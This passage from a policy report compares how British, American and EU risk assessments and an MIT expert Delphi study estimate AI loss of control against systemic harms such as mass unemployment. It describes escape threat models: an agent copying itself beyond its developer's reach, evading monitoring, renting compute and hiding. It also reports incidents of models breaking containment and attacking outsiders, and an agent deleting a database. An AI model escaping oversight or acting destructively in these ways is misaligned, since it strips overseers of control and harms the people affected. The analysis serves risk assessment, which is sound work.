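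For malicious risks, analysts assess attackers' intent and capability and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine their assessments into a single percentage. These factors closely resemble Bengio and colleagues' conditions for active loss of control, which concern what an AI system tends to do, what it can do and what its surroundings allow. Analysts could apply the same method to an AI system that resists control, though they would have much less evidence about each factor.

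The scale would work badly for loss of control. A disaster that killed 1,001 people and one that killed everyone would both score 5 for impact, and a 0.1% chance and a one-in-a-million chance would both score 1 for likelihood. Some experts think loss of control deserves attention mainly because of how severe it could be, which the scores would not show.

### Where the UK put AI instead

The register covers only acute risks, meaning events that may need an emergency response. The government treats AI as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or the country's way of life. The Cabinet Office discussed AI under chronic risks in the 2023 edition and did not score it. It did the same in the 2025 edition, although it acknowledged that advances in AI had implications for both acute and chronic risks.

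The UK government published a separate *Chronic Risks Analysis* in July 2025. It identifies 26 chronic risks, from climate change to skills shortages, but doesn't score them because, it says, "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments" are less effective for risks that are systemic and enduring.

Officials instead reviewed the literature, held workshops about possible futures and mapped how the risks might affect one another. They advise organisations to use the results in a similar way. A firm might pick several risks, perhaps at random, write short stories about how they could combine, and trace the consequences up to 20 years ahead. The advice includes "Do not limit yourself to what seems likely or acceptable." This approach is sensible for finding weaknesses in a plan, but it can't show which danger is more probable.

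Much of the four-page entry on AI concerns misuse, including disinformation, fraud, cyberattacks and child abuse images. It also covers biased decisions, the concentration of power in a few technology companies and the effects of automation on jobs. If businesses automate more cognitive tasks, the government could collect less income tax because fewer people would have jobs. The longer-term uncertainties include how many jobs AI will displace and whether countries will enter an AI arms race. The entry mentions that AI could outpace safety measures, but it describes no scenario in which AI systems escape human control.

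The label "chronic" fits gradual job losses and passive loss of control, in which people slowly hand over decisions, but it fits active loss of control poorly, because that could happen suddenly and need an emergency response. The government labelled AI a chronic risk and then left loss of control out of its analysis of chronic risks, so by the end of 2025 active loss of control had no entry in either public document. The classified assessment could include it, since the government keeps some highly sensitive risks out of the public register.

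### The request to add loss of control

In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, answered on 25 February without saying whether it would. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), he wrote that the government keeps all the risks in the register under review and that the 2025 edition refers to AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

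At least one department has therefore identified such scenarios. Jarvis didn't say whether the department had also estimated their likelihood.

The next edition came out on 14 July 2026 with 95 risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), seven were new. The additions the government named include interference in democracy, cyberattacks on water and data infrastructure, and disruption to the criminal justice system, but not loss of control of AI. The UK government's guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk. It requires departments to show how chronic risks make acute ones worse, so AI could raise a cyberattack's score without having a score of its own.

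Another addition relevant to systemic risk is "digital resilience failure", which the government based on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024 and linked to people's growing reliance on vulnerable technology. It resembles the single points of failure that the international report discusses. Officials can evidently score a structural danger once they can describe it as an event with a beginning, and more easily if something similar has already happened.

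In October 2026, the government described loss of control in terms that suit an acute risk. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work to prepare for serious incidents involving autonomous AI agents, and warned that these could unfold faster and spread more widely than those governments are designed to handle. It also listed loss of control among the risks that hospitals and utilities need protection from, again without giving a likelihood.

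### Six catastrophes in an American assessment

A 2022 law required American officials to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned the work from a research centre run by RAND, a research organisation. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards and does not necessarily reflect the department's views. Its summary gives these likelihoods:

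| Hazard | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years |
| Warming of more than 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Published estimates from negligible to above 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure |
| AI catastrophe | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

The best probability estimates are for natural hazards. Geologists can date past eruptions and astronomers can track asteroids, but nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes. Willis and colleagues found little empirical evidence about the likelihood or consequences of AI risk, and little rigorous modelling to make up for it. They were also not confident about how much the risk was changing.

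They also put very different outcomes in the same row for AI. AI might make nuclear war or pandemics worse, destabilise economies and governments, or disempower humans. Their one statement about likelihood covers all of these, so readers can't use it to compare systemic risk with loss of control.

The quality of the evidence doesn't fully explain which risks were given a probability. The British government gives a percentage for a catastrophic pandemic, but Willis and colleagues' summary does not. For nuclear war, the summary reports a range of published estimates so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The summary could have reported the range of estimates for AI in the same way. Whether assessors give a risk a probability therefore depends partly on their methods and on what they think a probability is for.

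### Too little evidence

Willis and colleagues did not focus on probabilities, partly because AI risk is entirely new. Structured surveys of experts can help when data are scarce, but they thought such surveys would probably be inadequate for very new or poorly understood risks. They would have low confidence in estimates "derived from any source for the foreseeable future". They also warn against interpreting low confidence as low probability.

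The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this more forcefully. Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of similar past events, as an insurer does with house fires. The essay considers several possible reference classes for AI, including accidents that caused mass deaths, and concludes that none helps. Past industrial accidents are no guide to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or whether people would lose control of it. Without a suitable reference class, the essay argues, a probability isn't justified enough to be a legitimate basis for policy.

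The UK has nevertheless scored an event in its register that has never happened, a nuclear miscalculation that doesn't involve Britain or its allies. Near misses and decades of research give analysts more to work with than they have for AI, but there are no past nuclear wars of this kind to count. Officials are sometimes willing to estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event if they need to plan for it.

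There is also an argument for giving a number even when the evidence is poor, because policymakers can't avoid using one. Suppose a government is considering a £100 million measure against a disaster that would cost £100 billion. If the measure has no other benefits, it is worth the money only if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points. Ministers who approve or reject it are in effect judging whether it does. Publishing an estimate would let others challenge that judgement, though it wouldn't make the estimate any better founded.

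The lack of precedent makes it harder to estimate the probability of active loss of control than of most systemic risks. Economists have data on recessions, layoffs and earlier waves of automation, and engineers have data on IT outages, but these data cover only the milder systemic harms. No economy has ever had machines that could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, so a permanent collapse in the demand for labour has no precedent either.

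### The limits of forecasting

In Annex A, the UK government called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool". Forecasts rest on assumptions about the future, may draw on too narrow a group of experts, and often under- or overestimate technological progress. For AI, they may also leave out what people could achieve by combining systems, how laws and organisational culture will affect its use, and how willing the public will be to accept it. GO-Science also noted that many surveys about AI had small samples, poor designs or possible selection bias. For example, people who expected AI to advance quickly may have been more likely to respond.

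These problems affect the two risks differently. Laws, culture and public acceptance largely determine how quickly firms replace workers, so a forecast of unemployment that leaves them out could be badly wrong. Forecasts of active loss of control depend more on predicting capabilities. Those predictions need to account for combinations of systems, because several limited systems might together do something that none of them could do alone.

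GO-Science's criticism of forecasting is compatible with publishing some forecasts. It wrote that quantitative forecasts are stronger when combined with qualitative insight, which is a reason to print them next to its scenarios. It also reported surveys from 2011 to 2022, whose estimates of when human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing ranged from 2040 to 2068. But it gave no figure for how likely an existential threat was. It is natural to guess that the limits of forecasting were the reason, though GO-Science never said so.

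### Slow harms and human decisions

The UK government's reason for not scoring chronic risks applies mainly to systemic risk. The register's method needs an event and a deadline, and gradual erosion has neither. Even for a sudden event, a five-year window can make a long-term danger look small. If a disaster has a 20% chance over 50 years, and the risk is the same every year, its chance over five years is about 2%.

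That is an argument against short windows and vague outcomes rather than against giving probabilities. Climate change is a chronic risk too, and the IPCC publishes likelihoods for parts of it. A forecaster could estimate the chance that British unemployment will stay above 12% for two years at some point before 2040. Working out how much of the rise was due to AI would be harder.

Willis and colleagues also say that the likelihood of an AI catastrophe depends on human decisions about safety and use. Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast of mass unemployment could change the outcome by leading a government to retrain workers. If the retraining worked, the forecast would look wrong even if it had been reasonable at the time.

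But the UK scores the risk of terrorism, which also depends on human decisions. The usual solution is a conditional estimate, which gives the probability under a stated policy. For example, a panel might put a danger at 8% with no new rules and 5% with compulsory testing, so ministers could see roughly how much testing might reduce the risk. GO-Science could have used its 2030 scenarios as a baseline, because they left out new government interventions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study, asked experts for probabilities both with and without practical measures to reduce the risks.

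Systemic risks are especially hard to forecast because they depend on policy. Millions of employers, workers and voters influence what happens to jobs, and governments can keep changing course for years after the harm begins. Active loss of control depends more on choices that a few developers and regulators make beforehand, and if they choose badly, later decisions may make little difference.

Willis and colleagues also objected to using probabilities to compare the six hazards. They argued that the hazards arise from such different processes that a focus on probabilities "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They therefore asked the same questions about each hazard, such as how it could happen and how good the evidence was. The same concern applies to systemic risk and loss of control, which also arise very differently. But assessors can publish a percentage as well as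 an explanation, as the British register does.

### Reasons the documents do not give

The vagueness of the term "loss of control" would be a good reason not to give a probability for it, though none of these assessments states that reason. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but falls short of the thresholds American agencies use for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but not impossible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible. Someone could reasonably consider a deviation almost certain and strict loss of control very improbable.

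A probability is hard to interpret without a scenario. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* reported a 10–20% chance of losing control of an AI system in the next five years, and used the UK's assessment as a benchmark. On the British scale, that would score a 4 for likelihood, the same as the catastrophic pandemic. But the pandemic score refers to a detailed scenario. If the AI figure includes cases where engineers could stop the agent within a day, the two risks differ greatly in severity despite having the same likelihood score.

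Systemic risks are easier to define because statisticians already measure unemployment, wages and market shares. For loss of control, someone would first have to decide what counts as control and how hard it must be to regain before it counts as lost. The British register handles this problem by describing a scenario before scoring it. Jarvis's answer suggests that the government has already described a scenario for loss of control.

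Disagreement over a number among advisers from about 30 countries is another possible explanation, but a weak one. It could apply only to the international report, and there the chair has the final say. The UK needed no one else's agreement for its 2023 papers and still gave no probability for loss of control. Governments also take part in the IPCC, which publishes likelihoods. There may be informal pressure, since an adviser from a country that is keen on AI would probably rather read that experts disagree than that there is a 10% chance of disaster, but there is no direct evidence of it.

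A better explanation is that the international report's mandate left its writers little room to make their own estimates. They could still have reported other people's estimates, as Willis and colleagues did for nuclear war. Like vague definitions, the mandate affects the assessment of both systemic risk and loss of control.

### Estimating the steps separately

Some researchers try to work around the lack of precedent by dividing a catastrophe into steps. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* surveys methods that range from opinion polls to simple models and fault trees. A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show which combinations of smaller failures would cause an accident. According to the survey, each method has benefits and limitations, and researchers should use more of them.

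*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six AI risks, with separate maps for sudden and gradual loss of control. These maps can show where people could intervene. To get a probability from such a map, a modeller has to estimate the chance of each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and state how uncertain each estimate is.

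Suppose a panel considers one route to loss of control over the next five years and agrees on these ranges:

- a 5–20% chance that a capable AI agent tries to copy itself outside its developer's control
- a 10–30% chance that monitoring misses the attempt
- a 20–60% chance that the agent then gets enough computing power to keep running
- a 10–50% chance that people fail to stop it before it causes a disaster

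Multiplying the lowest figures gives a 0.01% chance of disaster, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8%. This range is very uncertain and covers the three lowest bands on the British scale. But it is more useful than "deeply uncertain", because readers can see how to narrow it. If tests established that monitoring misses only 10–12% of attempts, the upper figure would fall to about 0.7%.

This kind of model can also mislead, because its results look more objective than the guesses that go into it. The steps may also be related, since an agent clever enough to evade monitoring would probably be good at renting computers under a false name. A modeller who measured each step separately, using ordinary agents, would then underestimate the danger. The model also covers only one route, so to estimate the whole risk, the panel would have to add every other route, including any that nobody has thought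 of.

Systemic risks are harder to divide into a sequence of steps than active loss of control because their effects can feed back into their causes. If firms replace workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, so other firms lose sales and may automate to cut costs. Economists can simulate such loops, but the results depend on what AI will be able to do, and much of their disagreement is about that. However, there is much better data on systemic risks than on active loss of control, where there is little data for each step.

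### Showing ignorance separately

Even a carefully calculated probability doesn't show how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, argues that probability works well for randomness, such as the roll of a die, but poorly for ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the die's faces. Uncertainty about AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, and Lohn proposes a way to separate it from randomness.

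Lohn describes a six-sided die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. The evidence directly supports a star on one face in six, a share he calls Belief. Only two faces are known to be blank, so a star is possible on the other four, and he calls this share, four in six, Plausibility. Someone who had to give a single probability might say one in three, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The three answers differ because half of the die is unknown.

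For AI, an expert would divide 100% into certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. Dividing the first figure by the sum of the first two, which leaves out ignorance, gives an ordinary probability. The numbers in this table are invented, but they illustrate why the method could help compare systemic risk with loss of control.

| Risk | Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
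|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting mass unemployment | 9% | 81% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| Active loss of control | 2% | 18% | 80% | 10% | 82% |

In this example, the columns other than probability show a good deal of evidence against mass unemployment and very little evidence either way about loss of control. More research could therefore change the estimate for loss of control much more than the one for mass unemployment. A minister who saw only the probabilities would think the two risks were equally well understood.

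The method still requires judgement, since the expert now has to choose three numbers instead of one. Analysts also can't reliably work out the three numbers from a published probability. Lohn shows that an estimate of 25% could come from an expert who claims to have no ignorance or from one who is 99.6% ignorant.

As a simpler option, he suggests asking how strong the evidence is that a harm will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An official report could describe both in words for each risk, even if its writers never agreed on a percentage.

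## What experts answer when asked for probabilities

In a late 2025 study, 272 specialists in AI risk gave the kind of probabilities that the official assessments leave out. On average, they saw about a 17% chance that AI systems pursuing their own goals would cause a catastrophe by 2030, and an 18% chance that AI would cause one by concentrating power in a few hands. The study counted a financial loss of just over $100 billion as a catastrophe. Loss of control and a structural risk therefore appear almost equally likely to cause harm on that scale, but neither figure is an estimate of how likely people are to lose control of their future.

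### How the study worked

The figures come from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study that Alexander Saeri and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland published in June 2026. Its three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third rounds, the researchers showed the experts how others had answered and the reasons they gave, then let them revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

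The study covered 24 risks, and experts gave probabilities only for those they said they had expertise in. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. An expert who expected a risk to cause real damage but thought disaster unlikely might give 60 points to "substantial", 35 to "severe" and 5 to "catastrophic".

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. MIT FutureTech, the MIT group behind the study, kept the second description vague on purpose and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies.

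### The figures for both kinds of risk

This table gives the average probability of a catastrophe by 2030. The first two risks are the closest to loss of control, and the others are mainly structural.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Experts claiming expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
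| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Governance failure | 14% | 5–10% | 155 |
| Inequality and unemployment | At least 11% | 11% | 66 |
| Loss of human agency | At least 5% | 5–10% | 127 |

The business-as-usual figures for dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and governance failure are from PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, a trade-press article on the study. The rest are from the study itself. Saeri and colleagues write that mitigation lowered the figure for AI pursuing its own goals by eight percentage points to 9%, which implies about 17% before mitigation. Where their text gives no exact value, the table shows limits inferred from their other results, such as their finding that every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe after mitigation and only five stayed above 10%.

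The order of the risks is much less certain than the decimal places make it look. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, and every other exact business-as-usual figure in the table falls inside it. The study therefore can't establish whether a catastrophe from concentrated power is more likely than one from AI pursuing its own goals.

That interval describes uncertainty about the average, and individual answers varied more. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about the chance of catastrophe than about the chance of milder harm. Disagreement was especially wide for dangerous capabilities, AI pursuing its own goals and power centralization, which have no historical record on which to base an estimate. Some experts thought it implausible that AI with current designs would pursue its own goals. Another expert expected that by 2030 AI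 could reliably do work that takes a software engineer 40–80 hours, and considered catastrophe "quite likely" without new safeguards.

Mitigation changes the order, putting inequality and unemployment (11%) above AI pursuing its own goals (9%). Saeri and colleagues say risks like inequality persist largely because of economic structures that technical safeguards on a model can't change. One expert pointed out that the companies developing AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, which makes concentrated power hard to reverse.

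But competition among developers is structural too, and mitigation cut its figure by more than half, a larger proportion than for either of the risks closest to loss of control. So the experts don't seem to have regarded structural risks in general as harder to reduce. One expert thought developers could easily do more to slow the race, for instance by forming a jointly owned insurance company to police one another's safety standards. This expert was less sure what would work between countries.

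### What counted as a catastrophe

The researchers defined each level of harm in ten areas, including deaths, financial loss, democracy and privacy. Catastrophic harms included more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, a power failure across several countries, permanent authoritarian rule and a total surveillance state. According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to use the highest level that applied. A disaster that killed nobody but cost $150 billion therefore fell into the same category as human extinction.

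An economic shock can reach that threshold fairly easily. One expert calculated that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year, and objected that this would count as catastrophic even if society as a whole were flourishing. The Burning Glass Institute found 1.5 million white-collar jobs missing in the United States in 2026. If AI accounted for all of them and each paid $70,000, the lost pay would be $105 billion in one year, which would also qualify.

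The low threshold also raises the estimate for AI pursuing its own goals. One expert described a coding agent that deletes part of a company's database while trying to complete its task, and imagined the same happening to American aviation records. That could be extremely expensive even if no AI system tried to escape control. Another expected many narrow systems with slightly wrong goals to cause economic and social damage, rather than one superintelligent system to take over.

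The experts also seem to have interpreted the threshold in different ways. The researchers' scale describes the top level of financial loss as "economic collapse", but the $100 billion threshold is only about 0.1% of annual world economic output. Some experts divided the threshold by five to get $20 billion a year and concluded that AI-assisted fraud and cyberattacks were already catastrophic. If all the experts had agreed, the average probability for weapons and cyberattacks would have been close to 100%, rather than 21%.

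The researchers raised the financial threshold for "catastrophic" harm from $10 billion to $100 billion because testers pointed out that some harms exceeded the lower figure every year. But "severe" losses still ended at $10 billion, so an expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had no correct answer.

### How a higher threshold could reverse a ranking

The study reports a single probability for all outcomes above its threshold, so readers can't tell how much of each figure comes from the very worst outcomes. This table uses invented numbers to illustrate why that matters.

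| A catastrophe means at least | AI-related job losses | Active loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion lost or 1 million deaths | 20% | 10% |
| $10 trillion lost or 100 million deaths | 3% | 5% |
| The death of most people | 0.1% | 2% |

Job losses are twice as likely as loss of control to cause a catastrophe at the lowest threshold, but loss of control is 20 times as likely to cause one at the highest. The underlying beliefs are the same in both rows, and the ranking changes because most of the imagined job-loss catastrophes are only a little above the lowest threshold, while a fifth of the loss-of-control catastrophes kill most of humanity.

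Two officials could both accept this table and still disagree about which risk deserves more attention. An official responsible for unemployment benefits would reasonably look at the top row, and one who plans for threats to human survival would look at the bottom row. The same disagreement could arise over the experts' real answers, which include only the top row.

One result in the study does reverse depending on the measure used. The researchers ranked the risks mainly by average severity, not by the chance of catastrophe. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* scores negligible harm as 1, minor as 2, substantial as 3, severe as 4 and catastrophic as 5. A risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic therefore scores 2.55.

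False information is among the top five risks by average severity and AI pursuing its own goals is not, although experts gave the latter a higher chance of catastrophe (about 17%, against 12.8%). A catastrophe scores only one point more than a severe harm, so a risk that very often causes moderate or severe damage can rank above one that is more likely to end in catastrophe. This makes the average severity scores unsuitable for readers who care mainly about the worst outcomes.

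### The effect of stopping at 2030

The researchers chose a five-year horizon because it was short enough for experts to base their answers on visible trends and long enough for AI to change considerably. This choice could affect how the risks rank. For example, an expert who saw no chance of active loss of control before 2031, but a 30% chance in the 2030s, would have to give it 0% in this study.

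A 2030 deadline can make slow harms seem more or less likely, depending on how the damage occurs. Lost wages add up each year, so even modest unemployment could cause more than $100 billion in losses by 2030. But if people hand over decisions gradually, they may not find out until much later that they can't take them back. One expert expected the loss of human agency to be badly neglected over the next five years, although those years might be the only chance to avoid the worst outcomes. Acting before 2030 can therefore be urgent even if harm by then is unlikely.

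The answers also date from late 2025, about eight months before Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) covered the study in July. The article connected the findings to news from the previous week that an OpenAI model had broken containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. The experts might have given higher figures after that incident, or after Mythos 5 attacked outsiders during the British government's tests in the same month.

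### Why the figures can't be added

The study's categories overlap, and several mix systemic risk with loss of control. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from malicious people and faulty systems as well as from AI with the wrong goals, so its 21.5% is not the probability that AI will escape control. "Loss of human agency" covers delegating important decisions, which is close to passive loss of control, but also feeling powerless and losing mental skills.

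Structural categories can also include cases of active loss of control. The study defines competitive dynamics as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe systems. If a company skipped safety tests to beat a rival and its model then escaped and attacked power grids, experts could count the disaster under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing its own goals. One expert who put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40% explained that it causes other harms, including unsafe deployment.

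In MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the probabilities into one figure. The chances of catastrophe from the five risks with the highest average severity add up to about 90%, but that would be the chance of at least one catastrophe only if no two of them could both happen. If all five risks described the same disasters, the chance would be 21.5%.

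For the same reason, nobody can compare structural risks with the risks closest to loss of control by adding up each group. The structural total would be larger partly because the researchers divided structural risks into more categories.

### Who answered

The experts specialise in AI risk but don't necessarily have a record of accurate forecasts. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best general forecasters did. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part. Of the 826 experts who were invited directly or nominated by colleagues, 20% completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks.

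These biases may have raised some figures more than others, which could distort the ranking. Experts rated only their own fields, and someone who thinks AI will never pursue its own goals is unlikely to make a career of studying that problem. A labour economist, however, has reason to study AI and jobs whether or not they expect mass unemployment. Selection could therefore have raised the figure for AI pursuing its own goals more than the figure for unemployment.

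The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that many of its authors also took part as experts. The researchers collected the answers anonymously, and authors with competing interests had no role in the design or analysis. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, so the study shows little about how experts elsewhere would rank the risks.

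One question avoids the problem of separate panels because all 272 experts could pick the risks that concerned them most, up to three out of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%, and power centralization second, with 23.5%. Dangerous capabilities received 21.6%, and AI pursuing its own goals was not among the five most common choices. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th by average severity. The researchers suggest that experts may have weighed concerns the severity scale doesn't fully capture, or that some risks came to mind more easily.

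### Estimates with a higher threshold

Earlier forecasting tournaments, in which participants estimate the probability of future events, produced far lower figures. Saeri and colleagues report estimates of 0.01–0.35% for catastrophe by 2030, the highest of which is about a fiftieth of the 17% for AI pursuing its own goals. The tournaments' stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, probably explain much of the gap, and the choice of participants may explain some of the rest. The tournaments' figures are for catastrophe from AI as a whole, so they don't show whether systemic risk or loss of control is more likely.

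An earlier Delphi survey by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2024) comes closer to comparing kinds of harm at the highest level of severity. Participants assessed the scope and severity of 40 risks to society, not all related to AI, and judged only three to be potentially existential: environmental degradation, environmental disasters and "loss of power by humans". This is consistent with the idea that a higher threshold favours loss of control. But "loss of power" could cover people gradually handing over power as well as AI systems seizing it, and severity ratings don't show how likely either is.

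### How the answers compare with the official wording

The figures mostly fill gaps in the official assessments and don't contradict their statements about likelihood. An expert could share the view reported in Annex A, that AI was highly unlikely to threaten human existence, and still see a 17% chance that AI pursuing its own goals would cause $100 billion of damage. Bengio and colleagues' finding that current systems couldn't cause loss of control is also compatible with the study, because the experts gave probabilities for the years to 2030 and for a much wider range of events.

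The study supports the official reports' description of experts as deeply divided. Like those reports, though, it doesn't show how many experts hold each view, because it averages their answers.

The British government's own method also wouldn't rank the risks using these numbers. All 24 business-as-usual figures lie between 5% and 25%, which is a likelihood score of 4 on the National Risk Register's scale. A catastrophe that killed more than a million people or cost $100 billion would get the maximum impact score of 5 if it happened in Britain. Mass unemployment and AI systems pursuing their own goals would then be in the same position on the government's chart.

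The experts' answers conflict most clearly with how the International AI Safety Report sorts risks. The experts gave concentrated power and competition between developers about the same chance of causing a catastrophe as AI pursuing its own goals, but the 2026 edition's chapter on risks has no section on concentrated power or competition. Comparing only its sections on jobs and autonomy with its section on loss of control therefore misses two of the structural risks that the experts considered most likely to end in catastrophe.

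## How the assessments signal priority without probabilities

Under a code of practice that the European Union published in 2025, companies that build the most advanced AI models agree to assess the risk that people will lose control of those models, but they don't agree to assess the risk to jobs. Official bodies can evidently give one risk priority over another without publishing a probability for either. They can also signal priority by calling for research on a risk or giving it more space in a report, although these are weaker signals than a duty to assess it.

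### What companies must assess under the EU Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to help show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent companies its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

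The Code's chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, in the Act's broad sense of the term. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5–15 companies would have such models, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the text. Those that sign the Code must always assess four specified risks:

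- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of control
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Companies must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include economic security and the concentration of power, but not unemployment. A company then decides which of the risks it lists are systemic, partly by asking whether they are specific to the most advanced capabilities. If it concludes that older models could automate much of the same office work, it can drop job losses from the list.

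The table compares the duties for the two risks.

| Step | Loss of control | Job losses |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the risk | Always | Only if the company finds that it meets the legal definition |
| Write scenarios and test the model | Always | If identified |
| Estimate probability and severity | Always | If identified |
| Set limits | Measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities | Similar tiers, or other criteria if tiers are unsuitable |

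If a risk is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, withhold or restrict the model as necessary, and repeat the assessment. It must also justify its decision to the AI Office before putting the model on the market.

The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists possible causes including deception, self-replication and power-seeking, so it mostly describes active loss of control. The five food wholesalers who came to depend on AI could each still shut down their own system, so their problem would probably not count as loss of control. Passive loss of control is therefore in much the same position under the Code as unemployment.

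### Probability and severity under the Code

The Code requires companies to estimate both the probability and the severity of each systemic risk, which the official assessments mostly avoid doing. The estimates don't have to be numerical. A company can rate a risk as "moderate" or "critical", or describe its probability as "unlikely" and its impact as "high". It can also give a percentage range for the probability and a range in euros for the damage. Unless companies explain their terms, their ratings may not be comparable.

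A company's decision about a specified risk also depends heavily on what its model can do. The company has to define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For example, one tier might be the ability to copy itself to a rented computer, and the next the ability to also hide there from its developer. Engineers can tell whether a model has reached a tier without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. Tiers are a practical way to manage a risk whose probability nobody can estimate well, but they don't help anyone compare that risk with unemployment.

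Companies must also estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can consider expert surveys. The AI Office may therefore receive forecasts about loss of control that no official assessment contains. The public may not see them, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

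### The dispute over the compulsory list

In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters moved discrimination from the compulsory list to a list of optional risks, alongside privacy, child sexual abuse material and threats to financial stability. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) objected to the change in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*. Caroli had helped write the AI Act as a European Parliament staffer.

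The drafters' legal reason was that the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a mediocre model can discriminate as easily as an excellent one. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, called this reading too narrow. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) points out that, according to the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities, and that the Act's preamble names bias and privacy. CDT also argued that discrimination can meet the drafters' own test, citing research in which larger models understood African-American English better but could be more prejudiced against people who use it.

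The drafters' reading fits the definition better. The preamble supports the critics' reading, but it explains the law and doesn't override it. Both sides are arguing about where a risk comes from, not how large it is, so the Code's omission of unemployment is poor evidence that the drafters thought mass unemployment less likely or less harmful than loss of control.

Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors suspected corporate pressure. They reported that someone at a workshop on the draft had argued for lighter duties on AI companies so that Europe would not miss out on new AI technology. Such pressure could explain why the compulsory list became shorter, but not why loss of control stayed on it. Perhaps companies objected less to testing for loss of control because some already did it.

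The AI Office's spending is more balanced than the list. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, a tender notice from 2025, invites contractors to help the office assess risks from general-purpose AI. One contract covers loss of control and another covers "sociotechnical risks", with similar tasks, such as developing scenarios, thresholds and tests. The whole tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. So the office was prepared to pay for research on social risks that companies don't automatically have to assess.

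### What the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for

Governments can also signal priority through the research they promote. In May 2026, Singapore brought together more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries to agree on priorities for AI safety research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, sets out those priorities. Its chapter on risk assessment has a section on downstream impacts (AI's effects on society), followed by one on loss of control.

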